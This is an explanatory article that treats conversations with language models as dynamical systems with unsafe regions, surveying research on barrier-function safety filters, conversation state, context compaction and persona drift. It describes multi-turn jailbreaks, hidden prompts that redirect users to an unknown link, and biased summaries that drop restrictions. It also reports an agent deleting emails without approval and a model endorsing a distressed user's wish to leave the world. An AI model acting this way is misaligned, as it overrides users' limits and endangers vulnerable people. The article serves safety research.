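# Conversations with language models as dynamical systems with unsafe regions

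## How control engineers keep a system out of unsafe states, and how the idea reached dialogue

A dynamical system is anything whose state changes over time according to a rule, such as a pendulum, a power grid or an aircraft in flight. Control engineers who work on safety ask how to keep such a system out of states that count as failure. Since 2023, researchers have asked the same question about conversations with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A conversation also changes step by step, and some conversations end in harm, for example when a user gets working instructions for a crime or follows advice that injures them. They propose treating these endings as an unsafe region of the conversation's possible states, and keeping the conversation from getting so close to that region that no reply can turn it back.

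### A car that has not crashed yet

A car is driving at 20 metres per second towards a stationary obstacle and can brake at no more than 5 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the car is still travelling at 20 metres per second when it is 30 metres from the obstacle, it is undamaged but can no longer avoid a crash. Full braking would only reduce the impact speed to 10 metres per second.

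The state of a system is the information about it at one moment that, together with future inputs, is enough to predict what it does next. For this car, the state consists of distance and speed. Both are needed because the same car needs only 22.5 metres to stop at 15 metres per second, so a distance of 30 metres can be safe or unsafe depending on speed. Inputs are whatever enters the system at each step. Engineers call the inputs the driver chooses, through the brake and accelerator, the control. They call inputs that nobody in the car chooses, such as ice and wind, the disturbance.

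The failure set contains the states in which harm has already occurred, which here means contact with the obstacle. The backward reachable tube is a larger region around it that contains every state from which the controller cannot avoid failure. In this example, those are the states where the remaining distance is less than the speed squared divided by ten. Engineers usually compute the tube against the worst disturbance they are prepared to consider, as *Forward Trajectory Steering for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) does.

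*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the distinction with a car in a forest. The trees are the failure set, and the tube also includes every combination of position and speed from which the driver can no longer avoid hitting one. The failure set is the same for every vehicle, but the tube depends on how the vehicle moves. If rain cuts the car's braking to 4 metres per second squared, for example, its stopping distance grows from 40 to 50 metres. Qadri and colleagues therefore warn against applying a boundary learned from one system to another that moves differently. This warning matters for chatbots because their makers replace the underlying model every few months.

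The safe set is everything outside the tube, meaning the states from which some course of action avoids failure for good. For the car, we can check whether a state is safe by subtracting the stopping distance from the distance to the obstacle. At 60 metres and 20 metres per second the result is 20, so the car can still stop 20 metres short of the obstacle. At 30 metres and the same speed it is −10, so the car can't stop in time. Engineers call such a score a safety value function. It gives the closest the system will come to failure from that state on if the controller does its best. Full braking holds the score constant, so a car that starts inside the safe set and brakes fully at the edge never leaves it, a property called forward invariance. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from control invariance, a weaker property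 that requires only that some suitable input exists. Forward invariance requires the controller in place to apply that input. The difference matters little for a reliable automatic brake, but it matters for a chatbot because the existence of a good reply is no evidence that the model will give it.

Wang and colleagues describe a safety filter as having three parts: a fallback policy that keeps the system safe (in a car, full braking), a monitor that checks each action the driver proposes, and an intervention scheme that replaces the action when the monitor rejects it. The simplest scheme is a switch that leaves the driver in control until the car reaches the edge of the safe set, then brakes fully. This restricts the driver as little as possible but can make the ride jerky.

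A barrier function gives a smoother correction. Its sign distinguishes safe states from unsafe ones, and a rule limits how fast its value may fall. If *h* is the distance minus the stopping distance, the rule is d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*, where α sets the strictness. With α at 0.5 per second, a car at 60 metres and 20 metres per second has *h* = 20 metres and may lose at most 10 metres of margin per second. Coasting would lose 20 metres per second, so the filter already requires half braking, while the switch would not brake for another 20 metres.

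### The bowl and the microwave

Many safeguards for chatbots work on one message at a time. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into acceptable and unacceptable, checks the user's request or the model's draft reply and blocks it if it looks harmful. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024), the paper that set out the control approach to dialogue most fully, gives an example that such a check would miss. A child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and the chatbot tells the child to put the food in a bowl and then put the bowl in the microwave. Neither instruction is objectionable, but if the child has picked a metal bowl, the result may be a fire. To prevent this, the chatbot has to tell the child early on to use a microwave-safe bowl, which makes the reply hardly any longer.

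Bajcsy and Fisac compare the chatbot's vague instruction to accelerating a fast-moving car towards stalled traffic, which causes no collision at once but makes one certain a few moments later. The comparison is loose. At 30 metres, the car's momentum makes a collision unavoidable, but a chatbot that has said "take a bowl" normally gets another turn and can still ask what the bowl is made of. It loses the ability to guarantee safety only if the child might go ahead without reading the next message. Bajcsy and Fisac require safety against every human action the designers allow for, so whether the instruction already lies in the tube depends on whether the designers allow for an impatient child, whereas physics sets the boundary for the car.

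Bajcsy and Fisac also gave GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the transcript of a similar exchange, in which a child whose parents are out makes popcorn in a covered bowl. They asked whether the user might have come to harm, and GPT-4 pointed to the material of the bowl, the trapped steam and the cooking time. They offer this as anecdotal evidence that language models can supply the common sense needed to define failure. The result also slightly weakens the case for control theory, since GPT-4 found the hazard just by reading the transcript, although it did so only after the popcorn was done.

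People who want harmful output may deliberately build up to it over several turns that look harmless. *Steering Dialogue Dynamics for Robustness against Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attacks* (Hu, Robey and Liu, 2025) shows a conversation that starts with the appeal of heist films, moves on to their plots, and then asks for a plan built from the strategies mentioned so far. A language model acting as judge scored the first two replies 1 (safe) and the third 5 (unsafe). *One Turn Too Late*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, cites recent studies in which such attacks still got past commercial models with advanced safeguards. Its method looks for the earliest turn at which the reply would give the user enough to do harm, which depends on the conversation as a whole.

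### The same terms in a conversation

| Control term | The car | A conversation |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | The transcript so far |
| Control | Brake and accelerator | The model's reply |
| Disturbance | Ice, wind | The user's message |
| Failure set | Contact with the obstacle | A harmful outcome, such as a fire |
| Backward reachable tube | Less room than the stopping distance | Conversations that can end in harm whatever the model replies |
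| Safe set | Enough room to stop | Conversations in which some line of replies still avoids harm |
| Forward invariance | The automatic brake never lets the car leave the safe set | The model's replies keep the conversation in the safe set, turn after turn |
| Fallback policy | Full braking | Refusal or redirection |
| Safety filter | Automatic emergency brake | A check that swaps a dangerous draft reply for the fallback |

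Several parts of the analogy between control systems and dialogue fit badly. A transcript does not record everything that determines where the unsafe region begins, and a safety mechanism cannot protect a boundary that it cannot locate. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes this problem in a system that had to judge from household sounds whether it was a good moment to start a training session. Background noise and family interruptions made its estimate of the situation less reliable, which weakened any claim of invariance, the property that a system starting in the safe region stays there.

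The fallback row has a different weakness. A car that brakes fully ends up stopped and safe, but a model's refusal can itself be unsafe. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Refusal to Recovery* that if a model in charge of a car declines to steer around an obstacle, its refusal causes the accident.

Wang and colleagues use a race-car model as their running example. Its state has five numbers and its equations of motion are known, so classical methods can handle it. They recommend approximations learned from data for systems that have many more dimensions or that engineers can probe only from outside. A conversation with a commercial chatbot fits both descriptions, so anyone who wants to find its safe set has to rely on an estimate, which can be wrong.

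The control and disturbance rows are the most awkward because papers assign these roles differently. The table follows Bajcsy and Fisac, who treat the model's replies as the control and the user's behavior as the disturbance, with an imagined adversary picking the worst thing the user might do. Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues wrote in *Taming AI Bots* (2023) that in a conversation "the human plays the role of the controller". *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) likewise treats the prompt, the text given to the model, as the control input, and measures how far it can steer the model's output. For passages from Wikipedia, well-chosen prompts of at most ten tokens (words or fragments of words) could make small models of the time, such as Llama-7b, produce the true next token in over 97% of cases. Hu and colleagues also enter the user's message as the control input in their equations, but they require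 safety against the worst message that fits the context, which is how an engineer treats a disturbance.

Which conversations count as safe depends on who holds the controls. If only the user does, a conversation is safe when no sequence of messages leads to harm. Soatto and colleagues derived conditions under which a user can steer a chatbot to any meaning it is able to express. If a real model met those conditions and had no means of resisting, no conversation with it would be safe. (They call the postulate behind the result the most fragile element of their analysis, and nobody could test it at the time.) Their remedy was to give the chatbot an input of its own, with which it can steer away well before the conversation reaches the unsafe region. A conversation is then safe if the chatbot can reply in a way that avoids harm whatever messages the user sends, and the set of safe conversations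 may be large again.

A user treated as the disturbance may mean no harm, like the child who wants popcorn. Engineers treat wind as an adversary so that their safety guarantee holds whatever the wind does. Physical limits make this feasible. In aircraft collision avoidance, Bajcsy and Fisac note, the analysis assumes limits on each aircraft's thrust and angle of attack. Because a user can type anything, they propose a bound on what a person might plausibly do, which designers can widen to all conceivable behaviour or narrow to reasonable behaviour. A wide bound will make the chatbot overcautious, while a narrow one leaves some users outside the guarantee.

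### Exchanges and word fragments

Researchers also disagree about what counts as one step. At the turn level, a step is a user's message and the model's reply. At the token level, a step is one token the model adds to its reply, and the user plays no further part until the reply is complete. The danger in the microwave example exists only at the turn level, since the child could still be holding a metal bowl even if a token-level filter made every reply unobjectionable.

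Soatto and colleagues worked at both levels in 2023 and compared safeguards for chatbots to obstacle avoidance in robotics. Around the same time, a post on an AI safety forum sketched a looser version of the programme. It proposed labelling regions of text as safe or unsafe, testing whether a model tends to stay in the region it is in, and looking for additions to the text that push it from one to the other. In 2024, Bajcsy and Fisac set out the full framework of failure set, safe set and filter, along with a theorem about what such a filter would guarantee. They offered a roadmap but did not build a working filter for dialogue.

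The first barrier filter for language models to follow was *CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024), which worked at the token level. Miyaoka and Inoue compared generated text to the path of a vehicle and undesirable text to an obstacle. They used a ready-made sentiment classifier as the barrier function *h*, with scores above zero for positive text and below zero for the rest, and attached it to Llama 3, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters. Before the model picks a token, the filter tests each likely candidate and removes those that would bring the score below (1 − α) times its current value. If the text so far scores 0.6, an α of 0.3 allows only tokens that keep the score at 0.42 or higher, while an α of 0.8 allows scores down to 0.12. In their experiment, the filter kept the text positive with fewer interventions.

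At α = 1, the rule requires only that the new score not be negative. Miyaoka and Inoue acknowledge that the filter is then equivalent to a blacklist that bans any token the classifier would reject. The barrier therefore adds only a limit on how fast the score can fall, and the rest of the filtering depends on the classifier. The car's *h* is useful because it subtracts the stopping distance and so accounts for what will happen next. Their *h*, the sentiment score, rates only the text so far, which is like measuring the distance to the obstacle and ignoring the speed.

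In 2025, Hu and colleagues applied barrier functions to whole conversations, using a filter that screens each user message in light of what came before. They noted that earlier barrier work had dealt with tokens and single-turn attacks. Work on tokens also continued. Miyaoka and Inoue published a later version of their own filter in *Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (2025), and *BarrierSteer* (2026) applied the barrier to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes to produce each token. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (2026), a survey, describes a method that puts one extra token in front of every prompt. Under mild technical assumptions, a token is guaranteed to exist for almost any language model that makes a toxicity classifier a valid barrier function without changing the classifier.

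The most exact results so far come from very small systems. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (2026) compares an ordinary barrier filter with a stricter one designed to keep a fixed distance from the boundary. It tests both on a transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) that handles only two tokens. Over 150 trials, the median closest distance to the boundary was 0.080 with the ordinary filter and 0.340 with the strict one, and no run crossed the boundary. Even in a system this small, 1.3% of undisturbed runs with the strict filter came closer than the intended margin.

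### What would count as carrying over

Almost any safeguard can be described in the language of control, so the description alone proves little. A stricter test is that a control concept carries over to conversation only if it yields a prediction or protection that a plain classifier, which judges whether the transcript so far contains something harmful, would not. A warning that arrives before the transcript contains anything harmful, while the child is still choosing a bowl, would pass this test. So would a reply that leads a conversation out of danger when a refusal would have left it there. Miyaoka and Inoue's filter at α = 1 fails because, by construction, it adds no prediction or protection beyond what a plain classifier provides.

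A classifier trained on conversations labelled by how they ended, instead of by what they contain, would estimate the backward reachable tube. The software would be of the same kind, and only the labels would reflect the idea borrowed from control. Something like this can happen unintentionally. Qadri and colleagues proved, under idealised conditions, that a program that learns constraints by watching careful experts recovers the tube rather than the failure set, because careful experts stay out of both.

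*TRACE* (2026) directly compares the barrier filter of Hu and colleagues with a detector that reasons over the whole transcript and weighs two hypotheses about it. The filter was trained on attacks on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, but in the comparison it guards Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different company. A boundary learned on one system may be in the wrong place for another, so a poor score for the filter would be evidence against that particular boundary before it was evidence against the concept.

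## What the state of a conversation is

Two numbers, distance and speed, are enough to describe the car. Researchers who apply control theory to dialogue have used at least five different things as the state, from a few thousand numbers inside the model to the whole situation around the chat, including what the user believes. The choice matters because a safety filter can distinguish two situations only if they have different states.

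The sizes below are for Llama-3-70B, an openly available model from 2024, after 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel.

| Candidate | Contents | Size | Who can see it | Enough to predict what comes next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | All text the model receives or writes | About 0.6 MB, growing | The provider; the user sees most of it | For the model's reply, apart from chance |
| Key-value cache | Stored intermediate results for every token | 42 GB, growing | Whoever runs the model | Same as the transcript |
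| Vector at the latest token | Activations at one position in one layer | 16 KB, fixed | Whoever runs the model | In theory almost always, in practice only partly |
| Learned summary of sentence embeddings | Numbers condensed from the meaning of the messages | Small, set by the designer | Anyone who has the messages | Approximately |
| Joint state | The model, the user's mind and the world | No limit | Nobody sees all of it | Yes, by definition |

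### The transcript and the cache

A language model computes its probabilities for the next token from its context, the text it receives as input. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) defines the state as the last *c* tokens, where *c* is the most the model can take in. Each step drops the oldest token and adds the new one at the end. Until the context is full, the state gets longer, which *What's the Magic Word?* contrasts with the fixed-size state of classical systems. The context includes text that users may never see, such as the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) and documents the system has looked up.

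Besides this text, the model's weights and its settings, only chance should affect the next token, because the software usually picks it at random according to the model's probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) note in *The Token Not Taken* that even this choice is reproducible if the random-number generator starts from the same point and runs in the same numerical environment.

In practice the numerical environment varies. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes a test in which a large Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000 times with randomness switched off and gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens, and then 992 placed Richard Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The differences came from rounding. The order in which the hardware adds numbers depends on how many requests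 it is processing at once, and a different order can change the last digits of the result, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. With the order held constant, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) reports that the problem persists.

Other users' traffic is therefore what control engineers call a disturbance, an input that nobody in the conversation chooses. The transcript can still serve as the state, but a filter should account for a range of possible replies even when the operator has turned randomness off.

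The key-value cache looks like a richer candidate for the state. As a model processes text, it computes two sets of numbers (keys and values) for each token in each layer and stores them for reuse. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number. For Llama-3-70B that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, about 70,000 times the size of the text itself.

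The cache is large, but it adds no information about the conversation beyond its text. *KV-LTM* (Kfir and Kfir, 2026), which proposes a long-term memory for assistants, shows that restoring a saved cache and appending a question is mathematically identical to rereading the whole text, given ideal arithmetic and the same model. Newer designs make the cache smaller. DeepSeek-V3 needs only 70 KB per token, according to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025). *Minima-KV* (2026) reports that three of every four layers in Qwen3.6-27B keep a state of fixed size, though the remaining layers still add 65,536 bytes per token.

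A car can be 60 metres from an obstacle at 20 metres per second on many occasions, so engineers can test that state repeatedly and mark it on a map of states. A conversation that returns to its opening topic is in a new state, because its transcript has grown longer. Nobody can list the possible states in advance either. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ texts of 20 tokens. Researchers therefore need a description that treats many transcripts as alike before they can draw an unsafe region.

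### Why the order of turns is no objection

Hu and colleagues write that multi-turn dialogue is "non-Markov due to the memory mechanism of LLMs". A system is Markov if its next state depends only on its present state and the new input. Dialogue is clearly not Markov if its state is just the latest message, since "Done, what now?" means something different after a recipe than after instructions for rewiring a plug. But this shows only that the state must include more than the latest message, just as a car's state must include its speed as well as its distance.

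The transcript contains the earlier turns in order, so swapping two turns produces a different state, and a different reply is expected. A change in the model's behavior after a long build-up is also expected, because the build-up is part of the transcript. To show that the transcript is not the state, one would need two conversations with identical text, model, settings and computing conditions but different probabilities for the next reply.

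### What a compact state loses

Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, call the cache an exact state but too unwieldy for safety analysis, so they use the vector at the latest token instead. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that in standard transformers this vector, though small, is almost surely different for any two different prompts, and that ordinary training doesn't change this. They also compared the vectors of 100,000 prompts, around 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike in any model they tested.

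So in theory the small vector identifies the entire prompt, and with it everything the model will do next. There are two reasons not to rely on this. The proof treats the numbers as infinitely precise, and computers store them in a few bits. A vector in Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each makes 65,536 bits, while singling out one token from the model's vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits. Beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible texts than possible vectors, so some texts must share one. (Most of those texts are gibberish, so this may rarely matter for real conversations.)

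Extracting the information is the more practical problem. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm that recovers a prompt exactly, but it needs the vectors at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last position's vector to future work. A safety predictor is usually a small network that gives similar outputs for similar vectors, so it may well miss a decisive one-word difference between two transcripts if their vectors lie close together.

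Suppose two children are making popcorn, each with a chatbot's help. One chatbot has said "take a microwave-safe bowl" and the other "take a bowl", and both children have replied "Done, what now?" A summary that records only a child, popcorn and a ready bowl is the same for both conversations. If each chatbot now says to start the microwave, the first child gets popcorn and the second may start a fire. A filter that uses only the summary has to interrupt both children or neither, so it will either interrupt the first unnecessarily or fail to protect the second.

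Hu and colleagues compute their learned state from the user's messages alone, assuming that the same messages lead to much the same replies. Two conversations with the same user messages would therefore have the same learned state, even if the model's replies differed.

A compact state can leave out a lot without doing harm, just as the state of a car leaves out its colour, as long as transcripts with the same summary are equally safe to continue in the same way. Nobody can check every pair of transcripts, but researchers can search for pairs that break this condition, and a pair like the two popcorn conversations is easy to construct.

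### Reading the state from outside

Engineers call a state observable if someone can work it out from the system's outputs. Liu and colleagues proved that an ordinary language model's state is observable when all of its text is visible, because the text is the state. A hidden system prompt can make the state unobservable. They ran GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B, both now old and small, with 100 different one-token hidden prompts and compared up to 100 tokens of output. In the worst cases, 35% of the hidden variants of GPT-2 and 20% of those of LLaMA-2-7B produced exactly the same text.

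They also constructed a hidden prompt that made the model produce the same first sentence as a harmless prompt and then send the user to a link that could have led anywhere. Until the link appeared, a user comparing the two conversations would have seen no difference. The user could not have guessed the hidden prompt either, because it was a set of numbers that corresponds to no ordinary words. The provider holds the prompt and can tell the two conversations apart, which is one reason to run a safety filter on the provider's side.

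Access to the model's internals is of limited help for safety. In tests on GPT-2 Small, the algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues recovered 20-token prompts from the model's activations without error, in 28 seconds on average. That matters for privacy, because anyone who stores activations is in effect storing the user's words. For safety, it yields only the text, which the provider already had, and anyone with the full text and the weights can recompute the activations. The hard part is working out what the activations imply about replies the model has not yet written.

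The reasoning that many current models write out before they answer is part of the transcript for as long as it stays in the context, even if the provider hides it from the user. Reasoning that a model doesn't write down takes place in its activations, so a monitor that reads only text will miss it. A tool that translates activations into sentences could fill some of that gap, but its sentences are another compact state. If the tool gives the same description of two situations that end differently, a filter that relies on it will fail to distinguish them, as happened with the popcorn summary.

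### The user's mind and the kitchen

The full transcript also leaves out facts about the world outside the conversation. Suppose the child and the chatbot exchange exactly the same messages in two kitchens, but one child has picked a glass bowl and the other a metal one. The transcript is enough to predict every reply of the chatbot but not the fire, so it is a good state if failure means that the model writes something harmful, and an incomplete one if failure means that somebody gets hurt.

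Bajcsy and Fisac therefore define a joint state made up of the world, the human's internal state (beliefs and intentions) and the AI's internal state. They acknowledge that in general no single party has access to all three. The AI's internal state represents the range of worlds and human internal states that fit what it has seen so far, and their filter has to keep the conversation safe across that whole range. The chatbot can narrow the range by asking a question, such as what the bowl is made of, and the filter can then be less cautious without being less safe.

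The joint state grows further when the model is an agent, a system that uses tools and takes actions as well as talking. Hydari and Iqbal describe an agent's state as the user's goal, the conversation, memory or retrieved material, the available tools and the environment. For an agent handling a refund dispute, the environment includes the order database and the support queue. These can change even when no new messages are added to the conversation, so the agent can send the same query twice and get different answers.

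### Cutting, summarising and starting again

Unlike a moving car, a conversation can jump from one state to another without passing through the states in between. Many chat programs let the user return the model to an earlier transcript by editing a message or asking for a new reply. If one reply in 100 from that point is harmful, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one harmful reply. Starting a new chat clears the transcript, which removes whatever had built up but also lets a user split a request across sessions. It does not undo actions outside the conversation, so emails that an agent deleted remain deleted.

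Some operators also cause jumps in the state by removing entries from the cache to save memory, for example keeping only those for the first few tokens and the most recent ones. Singh points out that this removal is irreversible. The user may then still see the whole conversation while the model works from only part of it.

Agents that work for hours often run out of context, and most handle this by compaction, in which a language model summarises the history and the summary replaces it. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) describes the procedure in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which shows users a warning after compaction that repeating it can make the model less accurate. The popcorn summary was only a filter's representation of the state, and the chatbot still had the full text. After compaction, the model itself works from the summary, so whatever the summary omits can no longer influence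 the next reply.

Summaries sometimes omit instructions that made the agent safe to use. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes an agent whose summary left out a user's restriction and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told it to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. At most 28.6% of the restrictions that real users had given to coding agents remained after compaction.

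Ordinary benchmarks would not reveal this. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found that forced compaction barely changed the task scores of models with very long contexts. In real coding sessions, however, compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times as often as descriptions of what to build. *Governance Decay* (2026) reports that an adversary can also bias the summary so that it omits a legitimate restriction.

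The barrier rule limits how much safety margin a single step may use up, but only for steps that the filter checks. If the filter checks only messages, compaction can move an agent into the unsafe region without any new message being sent. The filter would also have to check the summary before the agent acts on it. *Lost in Context Compaction* proposes a more direct remedy, a separate program that extracts the user's restrictions and stores them outside the summary.

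Memory features carry part of the state from one session to the next, and they lose information in a similar way. Kfir and Kfir cite a test of 97 questions about earlier conversations in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 0.918 when it read the complete history. ChatGPT, using the same model with its memory feature, scored 0.577. It had often recorded the relevant fact early on and then altered it while compressing the history.

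Kfir and Kfir propose storing each session's text together with its cache. They estimate that a user who exchanges 30,000 tokens a day would produce 49 megabytes of text a year and, with most of the designs they examined, 0.34 to 3.6 terabytes of cache. The caches work only with the model that produced them, so after a change of model the assistant would have to reread the text.

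## Whether model behaviour drifts, settles or jumps during a conversation

To predict danger, a safety filter needs a model of how the conversation's state changes. An engineer can use physics to calculate where a car will be in two seconds, but nobody has such equations for a chatbot, so researchers have to measure how its behaviour changes from turn to turn. The behaviour might drift gradually away from the chatbot's instructions or usual character, settle at some level, or jump, making most of its change in a single turn. A filter can catch drift several turns before it leads to harm, but a jump may leave no time to react.

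Many researchers expect drift. Kenneth Li and colleagues found in 2024 that models departed significantly from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation, as *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) recounts. They suspected the cause was attention decay, in which the opening instructions make up less of the text the model reads as the conversation grows and carry less weight in its next reply.

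### Distance from a reference model

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, dispute that drift keeps growing as a conversation gets longer. They compare a test model with a reference, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both read the same conversation, and the reference also gets the user's original goal. At each turn, they compute the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence *D* between the two models' probabilities for the next token:

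*D* = Σ *q*(*y*) × ln(*q*(*y*) / *p*(*y*))

Here *q*(*y*) is the probability the test model assigns to token *y*, *p*(*y*) is the probability the reference assigns to it, and the sum runs over all tokens. *D* is zero if the two models assign the same probabilities. If only two tokens are possible, and the test model gives each 50% while the reference gives them 90% and 10%, *D* is about 0.51. *D* becomes very large when the test model assigns high probability to tokens that have almost zero probability under the reference.

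Dongre and colleagues describe the movement of *D* with a recurrence, a rule that derives each value from the one before:

*D*(*t*+1) = *D*(*t*) + *g*(*D*(*t*)) + noise − intervention

The function *g* is the systematic tendency of *D* to rise or fall from its present level. The intervention is the effect of an action such as reminding the model of its task. The equilibrium is the level at which *D* does not change on average. If *g* lowers *D* whenever it is above this level and raises it whenever it is below, *g* acts as a restoring force that limits drift.

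They tested the idea in two settings. In one, a model rewrote a passage for eight turns under fixed rules (three bullet points, an academic tone and a word limit) while the user asked for changes that conflicted with the rules, such as a more conversational style or a personal anecdote. In some runs, they repeated the rules at turns 3 and 6. The other setting was τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations, where the model being tested played a customer with a goal such as changing a flight. The τ-bench results therefore apply to simulated customers and only indirectly to assistants.

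In τ-bench, *D* stayed within a narrow band and averaged between 5.8 and 6.9, depending on the model. Reminders at turns 4 and 7 lowered these averages by 6% to 12%. Another model rated how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal, and its ratings rose from around 2.8 to around 3.4 out of 5.

To estimate the equilibria in the rewriting task, Dongre and colleagues regressed the change in *D* from one turn to the next on the current value of *D*. The equilibrium is the value of *D* at which the fitted line predicts no change. They took a negative slope as a sign of a restoring force. The last column below shows one plus the slope, which is the share of any deviation from the equilibrium that remains a turn later. A negative value there means that *D* overshoots the equilibrium.

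| Model | Reminders | Slope | Estimated equilibrium | Share of a deviation left after one turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | No | −0.957 | 1.8 | 0.04 |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes | −1.250 | 0.6 | −0.25 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | No | −1.049 | 14.8 | −0.05 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | Yes | −1.007 | 15.7 | −0.01 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | No | −1.432 | 20.4 | −0.43 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Yes | −2.444 | 17.6 | −1.44 |

With reminders, the estimated equilibrium fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for LLaMA-3.1-8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for LLaMA-3.1-70B, which contradicts Dongre and colleagues' conclusion that reminders consistently lower it. It is also hard to tell how large a change must be to matter, because the paper reports GPT-4.1's divergence from itself, which should be close to zero, as below 0.05 in one place, about 0.7 in another and 1.8 in these fits. Two different models never agree completely, so *D* is above zero from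 the first turn and a level of 15 doesn't measure how far a model has drifted.

### Dice have the same slope

The bigger problem is the slope. Suppose someone rolls a die once per turn. After a six, the next roll is on average 2.5 lower, and after a one it is on average 2.5 higher. Regressing the change on the current roll gives a slope of −1 and an "equilibrium" of 3.5, although nothing pulls the die back towards 3.5. The same is true of any series of independent values around a fixed mean:

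slope = Cov(*D*(*t*+1) − *D*(*t*), *D*(*t*)) / Var(*D*(*t*)) = −Var(*D*(*t*)) / Var(*D*(*t*)) = −1

If *D* returned gradually to its mean, the slope would be between −1 and 0. At −0.1, for example, 90% of a deviation would remain after one turn. Every slope in the table is close to −1 or below it, so the values look like either independent noise around a mean or a process that overshoots the mean.

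LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders is the extreme case. According to its fitted line, a deviation of 1 above the equilibrium becomes 1.44 below it, then 2.1 above, then 3.0 below. *D* would therefore move further and further from 17.6 instead of settling there, even though this is the paper's best example of a lowered equilibrium. The most likely explanation is too little data, since eight turns yield only seven changes. In a series this short, even a random walk, which has no restoring force, tends to give a negative slope.

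This criticism applies to only part of the result. Dongre and colleagues found no sign that *D* keeps growing over the conversations they tested, although a series of dice rolls wouldn't keep growing either. They haven't shown that a conversation which has gone off course tends to come back. One way to check would be to shuffle the turns and repeat the regression. If the slope stayed the same, the order of the turns would have contributed nothing to it. A stronger test would insert an out-of-character reply into the transcript and measure how quickly *D* returned to its earlier level.

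They also give a limit on how far *D* can be from its equilibrium *E*:

|*D*(*t*) − *E*| ≤ λᵗ × |*D*(0) − *E*| + (ε − δ) / (1 − λ)

Here λ is the share of a deviation that remains after one turn (between 0 and 1), ε is the largest possible noise and δ is the average strength of the interventions. If interventions are stronger than the noise, the last term is negative. For example, it equals −2 when λ = 0.5, ε = 1 and δ = 2. The first term shrinks towards zero, so the formula eventually requires a negative distance, which is impossible. Yet this is the case in which they say interventions can lower the equilibrium.

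The mistake is repairable. Under the same linear rule, a constant intervention lowers the equilibrium by δ / (1 − λ), which is 4 in this example. The noise still moves *D* by up to ε / (1 − λ), or 2, on either side of the new level. Reminders can therefore lower the average divergence, as Dongre and colleagues claim, but they don't make the behaviour any steadier. (They present the bound as illustrative and do not claim that it holds for every model.)

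### Stable but unsafe

Even a real equilibrium could lie inside the unsafe region. In one example of the rewriting task, which had a limit of 130 words, LLaMA-3.1-8B wrote 170 words, then 160, and returned to 125 after a reminder. Without the reminder, it might have stayed at around 165 words, which would have been stable but over the limit at every turn.

Forward invariance means that a system that starts in its safe set stays there, so it also depends on the worst turn, not the average one. For LLaMA-3.1-70B without reminders, the largest departure from the fitted line was 7.9, more than half the equilibrium level of 14.8. If the unsafe region began at 20, a single departure of that size from equilibrium could cross the boundary. KL divergence also doesn't show where the boundary is, because a harmless reply in unusual wording can score high, while a harmful reply that GPT-4.1 would also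 have written scores low.

### Drift inside the model

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured drift in the model's activations instead of its output probabilities. They had three openly available models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each play 275 characters, from consultant to ghost, and answer the same 240 questions as each character. They averaged the activations for each character over the replies in which the model really played the part, and did the same for replies in its normal role as a helpful assistant. Subtracting the average of the characters from the average of the assistant gives a direction in activation space, which they call the Assistant Axis. A model's position on this axis is a single number that shows how close the model is to its usual character.

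Lu and colleagues found that this direction closely matches the main way the characters differ from one another in all three models, with evaluators and consultants at one end and ghosts and bards at the other.

They then had three other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual character in conversations about coding and writing. They moved far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI, although no simulated user was trying to make them misbehave. In one conversation, a simulated user in emotional distress grew attached to Llama 3.3. The model's position fell slowly, and the model eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

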